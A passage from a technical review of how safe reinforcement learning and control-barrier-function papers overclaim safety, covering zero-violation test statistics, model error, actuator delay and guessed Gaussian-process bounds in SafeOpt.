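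The claim about switching therefore depends on the experiment. Tsai and colleagues flew 40 ten-second episodes with each of four policies, one of which chose controllers at random and switched 987 times per episode on average. They monitored attitude, position and velocity, and no episode ended in an unsafe state. They call this result "strong empirical support" for their central claim.

If the episodes are independent, the result bounds each policy's failure probability at 7.2% per episode, and the average over the four policies at 1.9%. Forty episodes last less than seven minutes in total. If failures were equally likely at every moment, seeing none in that time would be compatible with a rate of 27 failures an hour. The paper reports no training seeds. It gives the largest pitch angle, about 19 degrees, but not the angle that would count as unsafe, so readers can't tell how close the quadcopter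 came to a violation. The promise of safety for all time is an overclaim, because neither the proof nor the 160 short flights establish it.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can learn behind a perfect safety filter without violations and without losing reward in the long run. The experiments use a simulated car that has to reach a goal among four pillars or drive in circles inside a wall. The more reliable filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car safely comes almost to a stop.

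With this filter, they counted no violations during training in five seeds, each with 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second. The count is strict, because it includes training and treats a clearance of less than two centimetres as a failure. But they don't report the number of episodes. If each lasted 1,000 steps, as in Safety Gym, the five seeds had a total of 500 episodes on the first task and 750 on the second. That would bound the average failure rate over training at 0.6% and 0.4%, but not the failure rate of the final policy, because the car followed many different policies during training.

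Zero violations was also the expected result, because the obstacles don't move and a stopped car stays safe. The benchmark gives no equations of motion, so the filter presumably predicts the car's motion with the same simulator that then moves it. The experiment is a good check of the filter's code, but it can't show what happens when the prediction is wrong, as it sometimes would be on a real car. A second filter, which uses a learned estimate of safety instead of looking ahead, did allow violations. Oh and colleagues report them and attribute them to approximation error. The abstract mentions "zero violations during training" without saying that this applies to only one of the two filters.

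Tabbara and Sibai claim the least. They train neural barrier functions from recorded data and test them as filters. With one fixed obstacle, their filter had no collisions in 500 runs with each of three controllers, which bounds each failure rate at 0.6%. In a version where the robot sees only images, the filter had no collisions in 50 runs with each of two controllers, which bounds each failure rate at 5.8%. With the third controller, it had two collisions in 50 runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%. They don't state how many filters they trained for these tests.

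Tabbara and Sibai's 500-run test can't show that their method is an improvement, because an ordinary neural barrier function also had no collisions. The robot in this test sets its velocity directly, so it is passively safe. On two other tasks, they call a run safe if it has fewer than 20 unsafe steps, and they chose the best checkpoints and settings before reporting results. They report costs as fractions of that limit, rounded to two decimals, so an average of 0.00 could mean nearly one unsafe step in every ten episodes. They don't overclaim, because they state that their approach offers no formal guarantee, and in their abstract they claim only better results than existing methods. But someone who cited the word "safe" from their tables could easily overclaim.

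The table compares these results with those of *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, which has far more episodes. All the bounds assume independent episodes.

| Paper | Clean record | Seeds | Bound on failures per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | 40 episodes per policy | not stated | 7.2% |
| Oh and colleagues | 500,000 and 750,000 training steps | 5 | unknown without the number of episodes |
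| Tabbara and Sibai, one obstacle | 500 runs per controller | not stated | 0.6% |
| Tabbara and Sibai, images | 50 runs with each of two controllers | not stated | 5.8% |
| *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* | 1,000 episodes per seed on each task | 10 | 0.3% per policy, 0.03% on average |

Even the last record doesn't show that the method avoided violations because of its proof. A policy trained only with a high penalty, and with no guarantee, also completed all 10,000 unicycle episodes without a violation. It tracked the path much less accurately, but the two policies had the same violation count.

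### Searching for failures

Random episodes are an inefficient way to find rare failures. In tests of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, for example, batches of 1.5 million simulations usually missed known failures.

Falsification replaces random sampling with a search for counterexamples. The researcher runs an episode and records its smallest safety margin, such as the shortest distance to an obstacle. An optimiser then changes the starting state, obstacles or disturbances to reduce this margin, and repeats the process until the margin becomes negative or the computing budget runs out. A random test counts a run as clean whether it misses the wall by a centimetre or by five metres, but the search can use the difference.

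One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that the controller never fails. But a search for counterexamples targets unusual situations, so the share of its runs that fail is not the controller's failure rate. A search that finds no failures doesn't put a bound on that rate either, because the optimiser may have converged on a near miss while a real failure lay elsewhere.

Rare-event simulation can estimate the failure rate itself. One version, importance sampling, makes dangerous conditions more common and then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a strong gust occurs in one episode out of 10,000, and the researcher simulates it in half of them instead. Each failure with a gust then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. If 50 failures occur in 1,000 episodes, all with gusts, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need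 about 100,000 episodes to see one failure on average.

Another version, called splitting, divides a rare failure into stages that are less rare. The researcher finds how often the robot comes within a metre of an obstacle, restarts many runs from those states to see how often they come within half a metre, and so on. If there are six stages and each has a probability of 10%, the failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A few thousand runs per stage can give a useful estimate where direct simulation would need millions. Both methods can give badly wrong estimates if the researcher misunderstands how the system fails. Importance sampling with gusts may miss a failure that happens in calm air, and splitting doesn't help if the robot fails without first coming close to an obstacle.

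Average costs estimated from simulation also need confidence intervals. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) gives an explicit formula for the number of independent episodes needed to estimate an expected cost. If the cost of each step is between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the formula requires about 60,000 long episodes for 95% confidence that the estimate is at most 1 below the true value. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer episodes are enough if costs vary little between them.

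Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use 128 trajectories for each such estimate in simulation. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around tyres, with five seeds, and its costs stayed within the limit throughout learning. The car had delays in its motors and in the system that measured its position, which a simulator can easily leave out. But hardware trials are slow, so researchers can run only a few, and the resulting statistical bounds are weak. *SEVI* (2026) gives each method three independent three-hour sessions on a robot that learns to insert a USB plug. Even nine hours without an unsafe event would be compatible with a true rate of one every three hours.

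### The case for simulation

Many researchers would reply that people run simulations to find faults cheaply and without damaging a robot, not to prove that failures are impossible. Simulation is very good at finding common faults. If a controller fails in 1% of episodes, a run of 300 episodes will include at least one failure about 95% of the time. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* groups a shielding method called MPS with the provably safe methods, but MPS violated the constraint in 2.2% of episodes in the unicycle test. The paper links these failures to running the controller at intervals, which a reader of the theory alone could have missed.

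A bound on the failure rate is itself a useful result. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) uses such bounds as its main measure for comparing training methods, with 1,000 samples and a confidence parameter of 0.001. For 1,000 episodes without a violation, the binomial calculation gives an upper bound of 0.7% at 99.9% confidence. That may be good enough for a slow warehouse robot with soft bumpers, but clearly not for a passenger aircraft.

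Researchers can report a bound like this without running more simulations. For example, Tsai and colleagues could have written that, with 95% confidence, each policy fails in at most 7.2% of ten-second simulated flights under the tested conditions.

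## Guarantees proved for a nominal model

Papers often use the word "system" for both the equations in a theorem and the robot in the experiments, so a reader can easily mistake a proof about the equations for one about the robot. For example, Alan and colleagues describe their truck's controller as "provably safe". The proof holds for their model, but not for the real truck, whose brakes behaved differently.

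In the doctoral thesis *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, Cosner (2025) writes that the guarantees of control barrier functions (CBFs) assume a perfectly known model and state. These assumptions rarely hold in practice, and Cosner warns that violating them can lead to "false confidence and catastrophic safety failures".

### How model error enlarges the safe set

Suppose a filter enforces dh/dt ≥ −αh in the nominal model, where α is a positive constant, and model error makes the robot's dh/dt lower than the model's by at most δ. On the robot,

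dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ = −α(h + δ/α).

The quantity h + δ/α now satisfies the inequality that h satisfied in the model, so it never becomes negative if it starts non-negative. This guarantees only that the robot stays in the larger set h ≥ −δ/α. For example, if h is the distance to an obstacle in metres, δ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the robot could be 20 centimetres inside the obstacle. If the designer had placed the boundary h = 0 half a metre from the obstacle, the same error would be harmless.

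A larger α reduces the possible violation but takes stronger actuators.

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) formalises safety under input disturbances. The input that reaches the robot is u + d(t), where u is the command and d(t) is a disturbance of size at most M. The set C is input-to-state safe if the robot always stays in a larger set that shrinks to C as M goes to zero. This property describes how safety degrades as disturbances grow, so a system can be input-to-state safe with respect to C and still leave C.

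The designer can limit the growth by adding a margin to the filter's condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh + ‖L_g h‖²/ε,

where ε is a positive number. The disturbance can lower dh/dt by at most ‖L_g h‖M. The margin minus this loss is never less than −εM²/4, whatever the value of ‖L_g h‖, so the robot stays in the set h ≥ −εM²/(4α). A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee but makes the robot brake earlier or harder.

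### The cart with weak brakes

At p = 1 and v = −√2, the cart's stopping distance v²/2 is one metre. In the nominal model, full braking stops it just as it touches the wall. If the real brakes deliver only 80% of the assumed deceleration, the cart needs 1.25 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 0.63 metres per second.

A delay has a similar effect. If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, the cart travels 0.14 metres before it starts to slow down, and hits the wall at about 0.53 metres per second. With both faults, it needs 1.39 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 0.79 metres per second. The filter gives no warning in any of these cases, because h starts at zero and the filter calculates that full braking is enough.

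Even the larger set h ≥ −δ/α may not contain this cart. The derivation assumes that the filter can also enforce its condition outside C, where h is negative and has to rise. But the brakes can't make h rise while the cart is moving towards the wall. Suppose the cart starts at p = 8 and v = −4, where h is again zero, and α = 1. The weak brakes lower dh/dt by at most 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the formula gives h ≥ −0.8, but the cart hits the wall at 1.79 metres per second, where h = −1.6.

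The extra margin doesn't help either, because with α = 1 it changes the cart's constraint to u ≥ 1 − h/|v| + |v|/ε, which requires more than full braking near the boundary. A paper that relies on the larger set therefore also has to show that the actuators can satisfy the filter's condition throughout that set. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026) addresses margins under actuator limits.

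### Why the simulator agrees with the proof

If a simulator uses the same f and g as the proof, the model error δ is zero in simulation by construction. Simulation can still reveal coding mistakes, badly chosen time steps or an invalid barrier, but not a difference between the equations and the robot. Running more episodes doesn't change this, because even a million episodes without a failure only bound the failure rate of the simulated robot.

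The truck in Alan and colleagues' experiment was a heavy road tractor without a trailer. Their model assumes that the truck accelerates exactly as commanded. Their barrier h is the distance to the vehicle ahead minus the distance required at the current speeds. In simulation, a lead vehicle braked hard from 16 metres per second, and the filtered truck kept h above zero. On the real truck, with the same recorded braking event, the filter consistently failed. The commanded and actual accelerations differed by up to about 4 m/s², partly because of a visible delay.

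The simulator reproduced the failure only after Alan and colleagues added the difference recorded on the hardware.

Simulation can test for model error if the simulated machine differs from the controller's model. Engineers can vary the mass, friction and delay, for example, but this covers only the errors they think of. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) have their controller learn a model from data instead of giving it the simulator's equations, so their simulations do test some model error. Their theorem bounds the probability of leaving the safe set over a finite horizon, provided a barrier condition holds under the true dynamics. The planner enforces that condition under the learned dynamics, so the theorem applies to the planner only if the learned model is accurate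 enough.

### Continuous-time theorems on digital controllers

The invariance theorem assumes that the controller responds at every instant, but a digital controller measures the state, calculates a command and holds it until the next update. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that satisfying the barrier condition only at each update is "not sufficient for safety", and adds a margin to cover the time between updates.

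On the cart, the problem appears near the wall at low speed, because the filter lets a cart at rest accelerate fully towards the wall. In continuous time, the filter would intervene an instant later. But if it updates every 0.1 seconds, the cart moves 5 millimetres and reaches 0.1 metres per second before the next update. The cart then needs another 5 millimetres to stop, so it hits the wall if it started less than a centimetre away. With 100 updates per second, this distance falls to a tenth of a millimetre.

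Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, observed this kind of failure on a miniature quadrotor. The filter was supposed to keep the quadrotor from hitting the floor when the original controller commanded slightly too little thrust to hover. Near zero vertical speed, where thrust has almost no immediate effect on h, the filter's commands swung between 14% below hover thrust and 37% above it. The quadrotor left the safe set, as it did without a filter. In a similar simulation, the filter failed even at 1,000 updates per second.

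One of the paper's remedies was to enforce a smaller safe set made from several barriers. The quadrotor briefly left this smaller set, which the paper attributes to model error or slow updates. It stayed inside the original set, so the smaller one in effect provided a margin.

A follow-up paper, *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024), gives a limit on the time between updates. It uses two barriers, chosen so that the input always immediately affects at least one. In simulation, the theorem covered the filter at 10,000 updates per second. The paper acknowledges that at 100 updates per second the tightened conditions had no solution, so the guarantee no longer applied, although the filter behaved almost the same without the tightening.

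With 60 updates per second, the two-barrier filter kept a real quadrotor in the safe set, and a single-barrier filter did not. This supports the two-barrier design, but the paper reports the theorem's required margins only for the simulation, so the flight doesn't show that the theorem applies to the real quadrotor.

*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves a weaker guarantee, similar to the one for model error. If the state changes little enough between updates, a slightly larger set is forward invariant.

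### Simplified models and the controllers that track them

When a proof assumes a robot can set its velocity directly, the real robot's safety depends on how well a low-level controller follows the commanded velocity.

Suppose the simplified cart obeys dp/dt = r, where p is its distance from the wall and r is the commanded velocity, and the filter requires r ≥ −αp. In this model, the cart slows as it approaches the wall and never reaches it. The real cart has inertia, and its velocity follows dv/dt = k(r − v). Suppose k = α = 1, the cart starts at rest one metre from the wall, and the policy always asks for the fastest approach the filter allows. The real cart hits the wall after about 2.4 seconds at 0.3 metres per second, without needing more than its maximum acceleration. From this start, it avoids the wall only if k is at least 4α, so the low-level controller must react much faster than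 the filter lets the cart approach.

Compton, Cohen and Ames (2024), in *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, discuss an earlier theorem that extends safety from the simplified model to the full one. It requires the tracking error to shrink exponentially to zero, which they say "never holds in practice". They prove a version that allows some error to remain if the filter's condition includes a large enough margin. In a simulation much like the cart example, the robot without a margin entered the unsafe region even from starting states in the set calculated for that case. With a margin of 1, it stayed safe when started in the corresponding set.

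They also define a margin that adapts to the robot's state. It is the smallest margin for which a simulation of the full robot satisfies a barrier condition at all future times, so safety follows directly from the definition. In practice, they trained a model on many simulations to predict this margin and tested it on a hopping robot. The theorem doesn't cover prediction errors or any difference between the simulator and the robot. The abstract presents the proof and the learned version separately, which is fair.

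*Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (2024) connects the reduced-order and full-order models with a simulation function, which relates a complicated system's behaviour to a simpler one's. It claims safety for "the original full-order model" and presents hardware demonstrations separately. This wording is accurate because a guarantee for the full-order model is not a guarantee for the hardware.

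### Actuator delay

Delays are typically milliseconds for robots and a few tenths of a second for automated vehicles, according to *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021). At the speed of the truck experiment, a vehicle travels 4.8 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds.

A known delay is relatively easy to handle. The controller predicts the state at the moment its command will take effect and applies the barrier condition to that state. For the cart at v = −√2, this means braking 14 centimetres earlier. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) combines known delays with digital updates, and *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) adds constraints on the state and input. An unknown or changing delay is harder because the prediction may be wrong. Alan and colleagues include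 the effect of the truck's delay in the disturbance instead of modelling the delay separately.

### Contact and moving obstacles

Contact with the ground can violate a model's assumptions. When a walking robot's foot strikes the floor, its velocity can change almost instantly, which the smooth equations in the standard theorem don't describe. The available force also depends on the surface, so a guarantee proved for dry ground may rely on more braking force than wet ground provides.

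*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023) uses a safety filter for a four-legged robot that considers only the robot's position and heading and does not model contact. An existing walking controller turns the filter's speed and turning commands into leg movements. The paper credits part of its success to "a reliable tracking controller" and compares the commanded and actual speeds. This comparison matters for the safety claim because a slipping foot would appear as a tracking error.

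Moving vehicles and people are another source of error. If the wall moves towards the cart at 0.2 metres per second, the cart's stopping distance from v = −√2 rises from 1 metre to 1.30. Molnar and colleagues include such motion in the barrier condition. In their car-following simulation, the automated car kept a safe distance when it had exact values for the position and speed of the car ahead, but not when the measurements had errors. A filter with a margin for the largest possible errors restored safety.

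Their guarantee requires known limits on these errors. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be hard to find, but expect cautious estimates to be usually available. For the truck, Alan and colleagues assume that the lead vehicle never brakes harder than 10 m/s² or accelerates faster than 5 m/s². Testing the truck's own brakes can't confirm these assumptions because they concern another driver.

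### Margins and the evidence for them

If the model error lowers dh/dt by at most δ, a filter can keep the robot inside the original set by requiring dh/dt ≥ −αh + δ in the model. The robot then satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh, as long as its actuators can deliver the extra effort.

For the cart, the designer can instead build the margin into the stopping distance. If the brakes deliver at least 80% of their nominal deceleration and respond within 0.1 seconds, the cart must start braking fully at a distance of 0.1|v| + v²/1.6, or 1.39 metres for v = −√2. If the brakes work perfectly, it stops 39 centimetres short of the wall. If they deliver only 70%, it needs 1.57 metres and hits the wall.

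The margin that Alan and colleagues used comes from *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) and is stronger near the boundary of the safe set. They replaced the constant ε with ε₀e^(λh) and ran the truck three times with each of nine settings. The table lists the settings from the strongest guarantee to the weakest, with the lowest h the theory allows, the lowest h measured, and the increase in the normal following distance, which was meant to be 25 metres.

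| Guaranteed minimum h (m) | Measured minimum h (m) | Extra following distance (m) | ε₀ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.8 | −1.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −4.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| −5.6 | −1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| −7.0 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| −7.6 | −0.9 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| −40.5 | 22.1 | 25.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| −151.9 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 3 | 0 |
| −202.5 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 4 | 0 |
| −253.1 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 0 |

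Every measured value was above its guaranteed minimum, which is consistent with the theory. Five of the nine settings also met the original requirement, h ≥ 0. But the setting with the strongest guarantee did worst in the measurements, while one whose guarantee allowed h to fall to −151.9 had a measured minimum of 3.0. The guarantees are therefore a poor guide to which setting works best on the truck.

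None of them rules out a collision either. When both vehicles are standing still, the required distance is 2 metres, so even h = −3.8 would correspond to a gap of −1.8 metres. Alan and colleagues state clearly that their theory doesn't guarantee h ≥ 0. The evidence that the truck can keep its safe distance comes from the test runs, and three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence. All the runs also used the same recorded braking event.

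The guarantees depend on the disturbance limit M, which Alan and colleagues set at 4.5 m/s², slightly above the largest difference they had recorded with the original controller. The new controller brakes differently, so it could produce a larger difference, as could a heavy trailer or a wet road. Other researchers take such limits from physical specifications or estimate them from data, but estimating them from data requires further assumptions. *Optimized Control Invariance Conditions for Uncertain Input-Constrained Nonlinear Control Systems*, for example, assumes that its learned model has reliable error bounds, which Brunke and colleagues suggest checking empirically.

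Hardware tests are more informative if researchers record the disturbance as well as the violations. A single disturbance reading above M refutes the assumed limit, even if the robot never leaves the safe set. If the disturbance stays below M but h falls below its guaranteed minimum, something else is wrong, such as the assumed input bounds or the code. If both stay within their limits, the run supports the guarantee, but only for similar conditions.

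Large margins also reduce performance. The most cautious setting in the table roughly doubled the truck's following distance, which would be a serious drawback in traffic. Cosner similarly warns that robust methods often make robots so cautious that their performance suffers. One alternative is to reduce the error while the robot is running. Taylor and Ames treat the error as unknown constants in the equations, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, and update their estimates online. Their safety guarantee still needs an assumption about how wrong the initial estimates can be.

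### When a model-based claim is fair

Researchers can reasonably reply that every safety proof needs a model. Taylor and Ames write that exact modelling is impossible in many applications, so requiring an exact model would rule out all proofs about real machines. Schoellig and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to treat the model error as a bounded disturbance or a probability distribution.

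A guarantee for a nominal model is fair if the paper presents it as one. To extend it to the robot, the paper has to give a limit on the model error, show that the actuators can handle an error of that size, and check that the resulting set of states includes no unsafe ones. The paper should also explain where the limit comes from. An engineer can test whether a cart's brakes deliver at least 80% of their nominal deceleration by loading the cart, warming up the brakes and measuring how quickly it slows down. A limit on how hard every other driver might brake is much harder to check, so a paper whose guarantee depends on such a limit should state it next to the word "safe".

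## Learned error bounds whose constants are guessed

A filter with a margin for model error needs a bound on that error, and many learning-based methods calculate the bound from data. They usually use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function at every input and gives each prediction a standard deviation σ. Papers then state that, with high probability, the true function lies within βσ of the prediction. The theorem behind this statement gives a formula for β, but one term in it is a property of the unknown function that engineers cannot reliably determine, so in practice they usually guess β.

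### From data to an error bound

A Gaussian process uses a kernel k(x, x′) to describe how strongly the function's value at x is related to its value at x′. A common choice is k = exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which values stay related. Suppose ℓ = 1 and there is one noise-free measurement, y = 3 at x = 0. At x = 0.5 the model predicts 2.65 with σ = 0.47. At x = 2 it predicts 0.41 with σ = 0.99, because the measurement provides little information that far away.

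If the measurement had been 300 instead of 3, σ would be exactly the same. For a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the measurements are and not on their values, so it doesn't grow when the function turns out to be wilder than expected. The factor β has to allow for that. In a form that a computer can evaluate, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) at every input x and after every measurement, where

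β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The terms are:

- μ, the model's prediction, and f, the true function, which is fixed (the probability is over the measurement noise)
- B, an upper bound on the norm of f, a measure of how large and how irregular f is
- R, a bound on the noise, in the sense that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R
- λ, the noise variance that the regression assumes
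- K, the table of kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, and I, the identity matrix of the same size (the determinant of I + K/λ grows as the measurements add information)

The norm of f is often the largest part of β. With noise of at most 0.01, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.01, k(x, x) = 1 and 20 measurements, the second term is at most about 1, and tightening δ to one in a million adds at most about 0.2. If f has norm 10, β is between 10 and 11, and no choice of confidence level can bring it below 10.

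### How SafeOpt uses the bound

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tunes a machine's controller by trial and error and is meant to avoid unsafe trials. Each controller setting has a score, and a setting is safe if its score is at least some threshold. The user supplies one or more settings known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the score can change between settings.

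After each trial, SafeOpt updates the Gaussian process and takes μ − βσ as a lower bound on the score. If the lower bound at a safe setting is 0.4 above the threshold and L = 2, every setting within 0.2 of it joins the safe set. Among the safe settings that could be the best or whose measurement could enlarge the set, SafeOpt tries the one with the widest interval. If the interval contains f everywhere, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting. If β is too small, the lower bound may be above the true score, and SafeOpt can add unsafe settings to the safe set.

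Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theorem's β with a heuristic. They list papers that set β to 2, 3 and 4. Researchers had good reason to replace the β in early versions of the theorem. *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2021) states one version with β = √(2B² + 300κ ln³((N + 1)/δ)), where N is the number of measurements and κ measures how much information they can carry. With N = 19, δ = 0.01 and κ = 1, β is at least 363, which would make the interval too wide to be useful.

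SafeOpt needs a bound that holds for a fixed function at all settings and times. A factor of 2 looks natural because a normal variable falls within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time, but that probability applies to only one random value. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes β as a hyperparameter that "controls the desired confidence level", without mentioning that β also depends on the function's norm.

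### What happens with β = 2

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the bound by itself. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 on the interval from −2 to 2. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set, and checked on a fine grid whether the function left the interval μ ± 2σ anywhere. On average, a function left the interval for 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets.

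The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so β = 2 must have worked well for some functions and very badly for others. The design of the test probably explains much of this. All the measurements came from inputs between 0 and 1, so most of the region tested had no data. Far from the data, the interval is −2 to 2, and a function that leaves that range there fails with almost every data set. The theorem covers those inputs, since a function with norm 10 can't exceed 10 under this kernel. But SafeOpt moves outward from settings it has already tried, so these failures don't directly imply unsafe trials.

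The second experiment counted unsafe trials. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with β = 2 on one function 10,000 times, each time from a random safe setting, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. With the theorem's β, the true norm and δ = 0.01, none did. The 28.62% also appears in their comparison of 100 functions, as the result for the worst one:

| β used | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
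|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| theorem, B = 2.5 (too small) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| theorem, B = 10 (true norm) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| theorem, B = 20 (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance is how far the chosen setting gets from the threshold (0%) to the best possible score (100%). The headline figure of 2,862 is much worse than typical, but the average of 3.95% is still about four times what δ = 0.01 allows. In the second row, the average is within the allowed 1%, but one function fails in 13% of runs. The theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, which is what an engineer with one machine needs.

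Even with the true norm, almost a third of the runs never started, because the algorithm couldn't certify any new setting as safe. Choosing a very large B for safety would often leave the machine untuned.

Even a correct norm doesn't ensure safety if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues set the length scale to four times its true value, roughly a tenth of the runs violated safety. The paper gives 12.57% for all runs but 9.43% for the worst function, and these can't both be right. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that many papers fix the kernel's settings in advance, and that it is often unclear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

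### Why nobody can look up the norm

The norm belongs to a space of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains weighted sums of kernel bumps and their limits. For a sum f(x) = Σ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), the norm is given by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

An engineer can't use this formula for an unknown f, because the weights αᵢ are unknown too. Physical intuition doesn't help much either, because the norm depends on the kernel as well as the function. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives the exact norm of sin(2πx), for x between −1 and 1, under three standard kernels of the same family as 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7. The function's steepest slope is about 6.3 whichever kernel is used.

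A finite set of noise-free measurements can show that a guessed B is too small, but not that it is large enough. A computer can find the smallest norm among all functions in the space that pass through the measurements. The true function's norm is at least that large, so any B below that value is too small. But a narrow spike between two measurements would raise the norm without changing the data, so the measurements give no upper limit.

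Researchers have known about this gap for years. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) uses a norm bound of B = 3 for a test function whose norm is 2, and describes deriving B from prior knowledge as "ongoing work". Wenzel and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that there was still no general solution.

Many papers assume that B is known, which is not an overclaim if the theorem states this assumption. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) requires a bound that is a "known positive scalar", and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same kind of assumption about a robot's dynamics. A paper overclaims when it runs its experiments with a guessed value of B and still describes the result as guaranteed.

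### "Only mild smoothness assumptions"

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) proposes a method for learning how a randomly disturbed system responds to different controls. For each control, the method estimates the probability that the system is in the safe region at a given time, subtracts a margin βσ, and tries the control only if the result stays high enough. According to the abstract, the method requires "only mild smoothness assumptions and access to an initial safe control set".

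A remark in the main text explains that β depends on upper bounds on two RKHS norms, one for the probability of being safe and one for the probability that the system can be reset. The method needs actual numbers for these bounds, whereas assuming that a function is smooth only means assuming that its norm is finite. In an appendix, Brogat-Motte and colleagues report that they set the safe exploration parameters for their simulations heuristically, based on "reasonable prior smoothness estimates".

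The word "only" in the abstract is therefore an overclaim, although the paper contains everything a reader needs to see this. Brogat-Motte and colleagues consider knowledge of the norms a reasonable minimal assumption, and suggest a cautious overestimate when the norms are unknown. Fiedler and colleagues had already pointed out in 2024 that nobody can tell which values are cautious without a way to relate the norm to something an engineer knows.

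### Using a slope limit instead

Fiedler and colleagues' own solution, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), removes the norm from the safety argument. It needs a Lipschitz constant L, which SafeOpt already assumes, and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. If a trial at x gave the measurement y, then for any other setting x′,

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ y − E − L|x − x′|.

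LoSBO adds x′ to the safe set only if the last expression is at least the threshold. If L and E are valid, every trial is safe with certainty. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe setting to try next, so the user can choose any β without affecting safety. In the comparison on 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached 90.9% of the best possible performance, better than every version of SafeOpt.

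This result shows that LoSBO explores well when L is right, but it doesn't show that engineers can find L. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L by evaluating the true function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which nobody can do on a real machine. They also point out that estimating L from trials doesn't solve the problem, because those trials would already have to be safe.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L and E are usually unknown as well. They make any smoothness assumption about controllers harder to justify with the example of a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by a factor a at every step. Starting from a distance of 1, after 100,000 steps the system is at 0.00005 if a = 0.9999 and at about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. The score can change enormously between two nearly identical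 settings at the edge of stability, where safety matters most.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe reply in a later summary for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), that L can come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and that practitioners have to judge it case by case. L is still a better constant to depend on than the RKHS norm, because an engineer can ask how much a controller's score could change if a gain changed by 1%, and there is no comparable question about the norm.

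### Estimating the norm from data

Data alone can't bound the norm, so every method that estimates it has to add an assumption. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates random functions that fit the measurements and calculates their norms. It assumes that the average of these norms, over infinitely many random functions, is at least the true norm.

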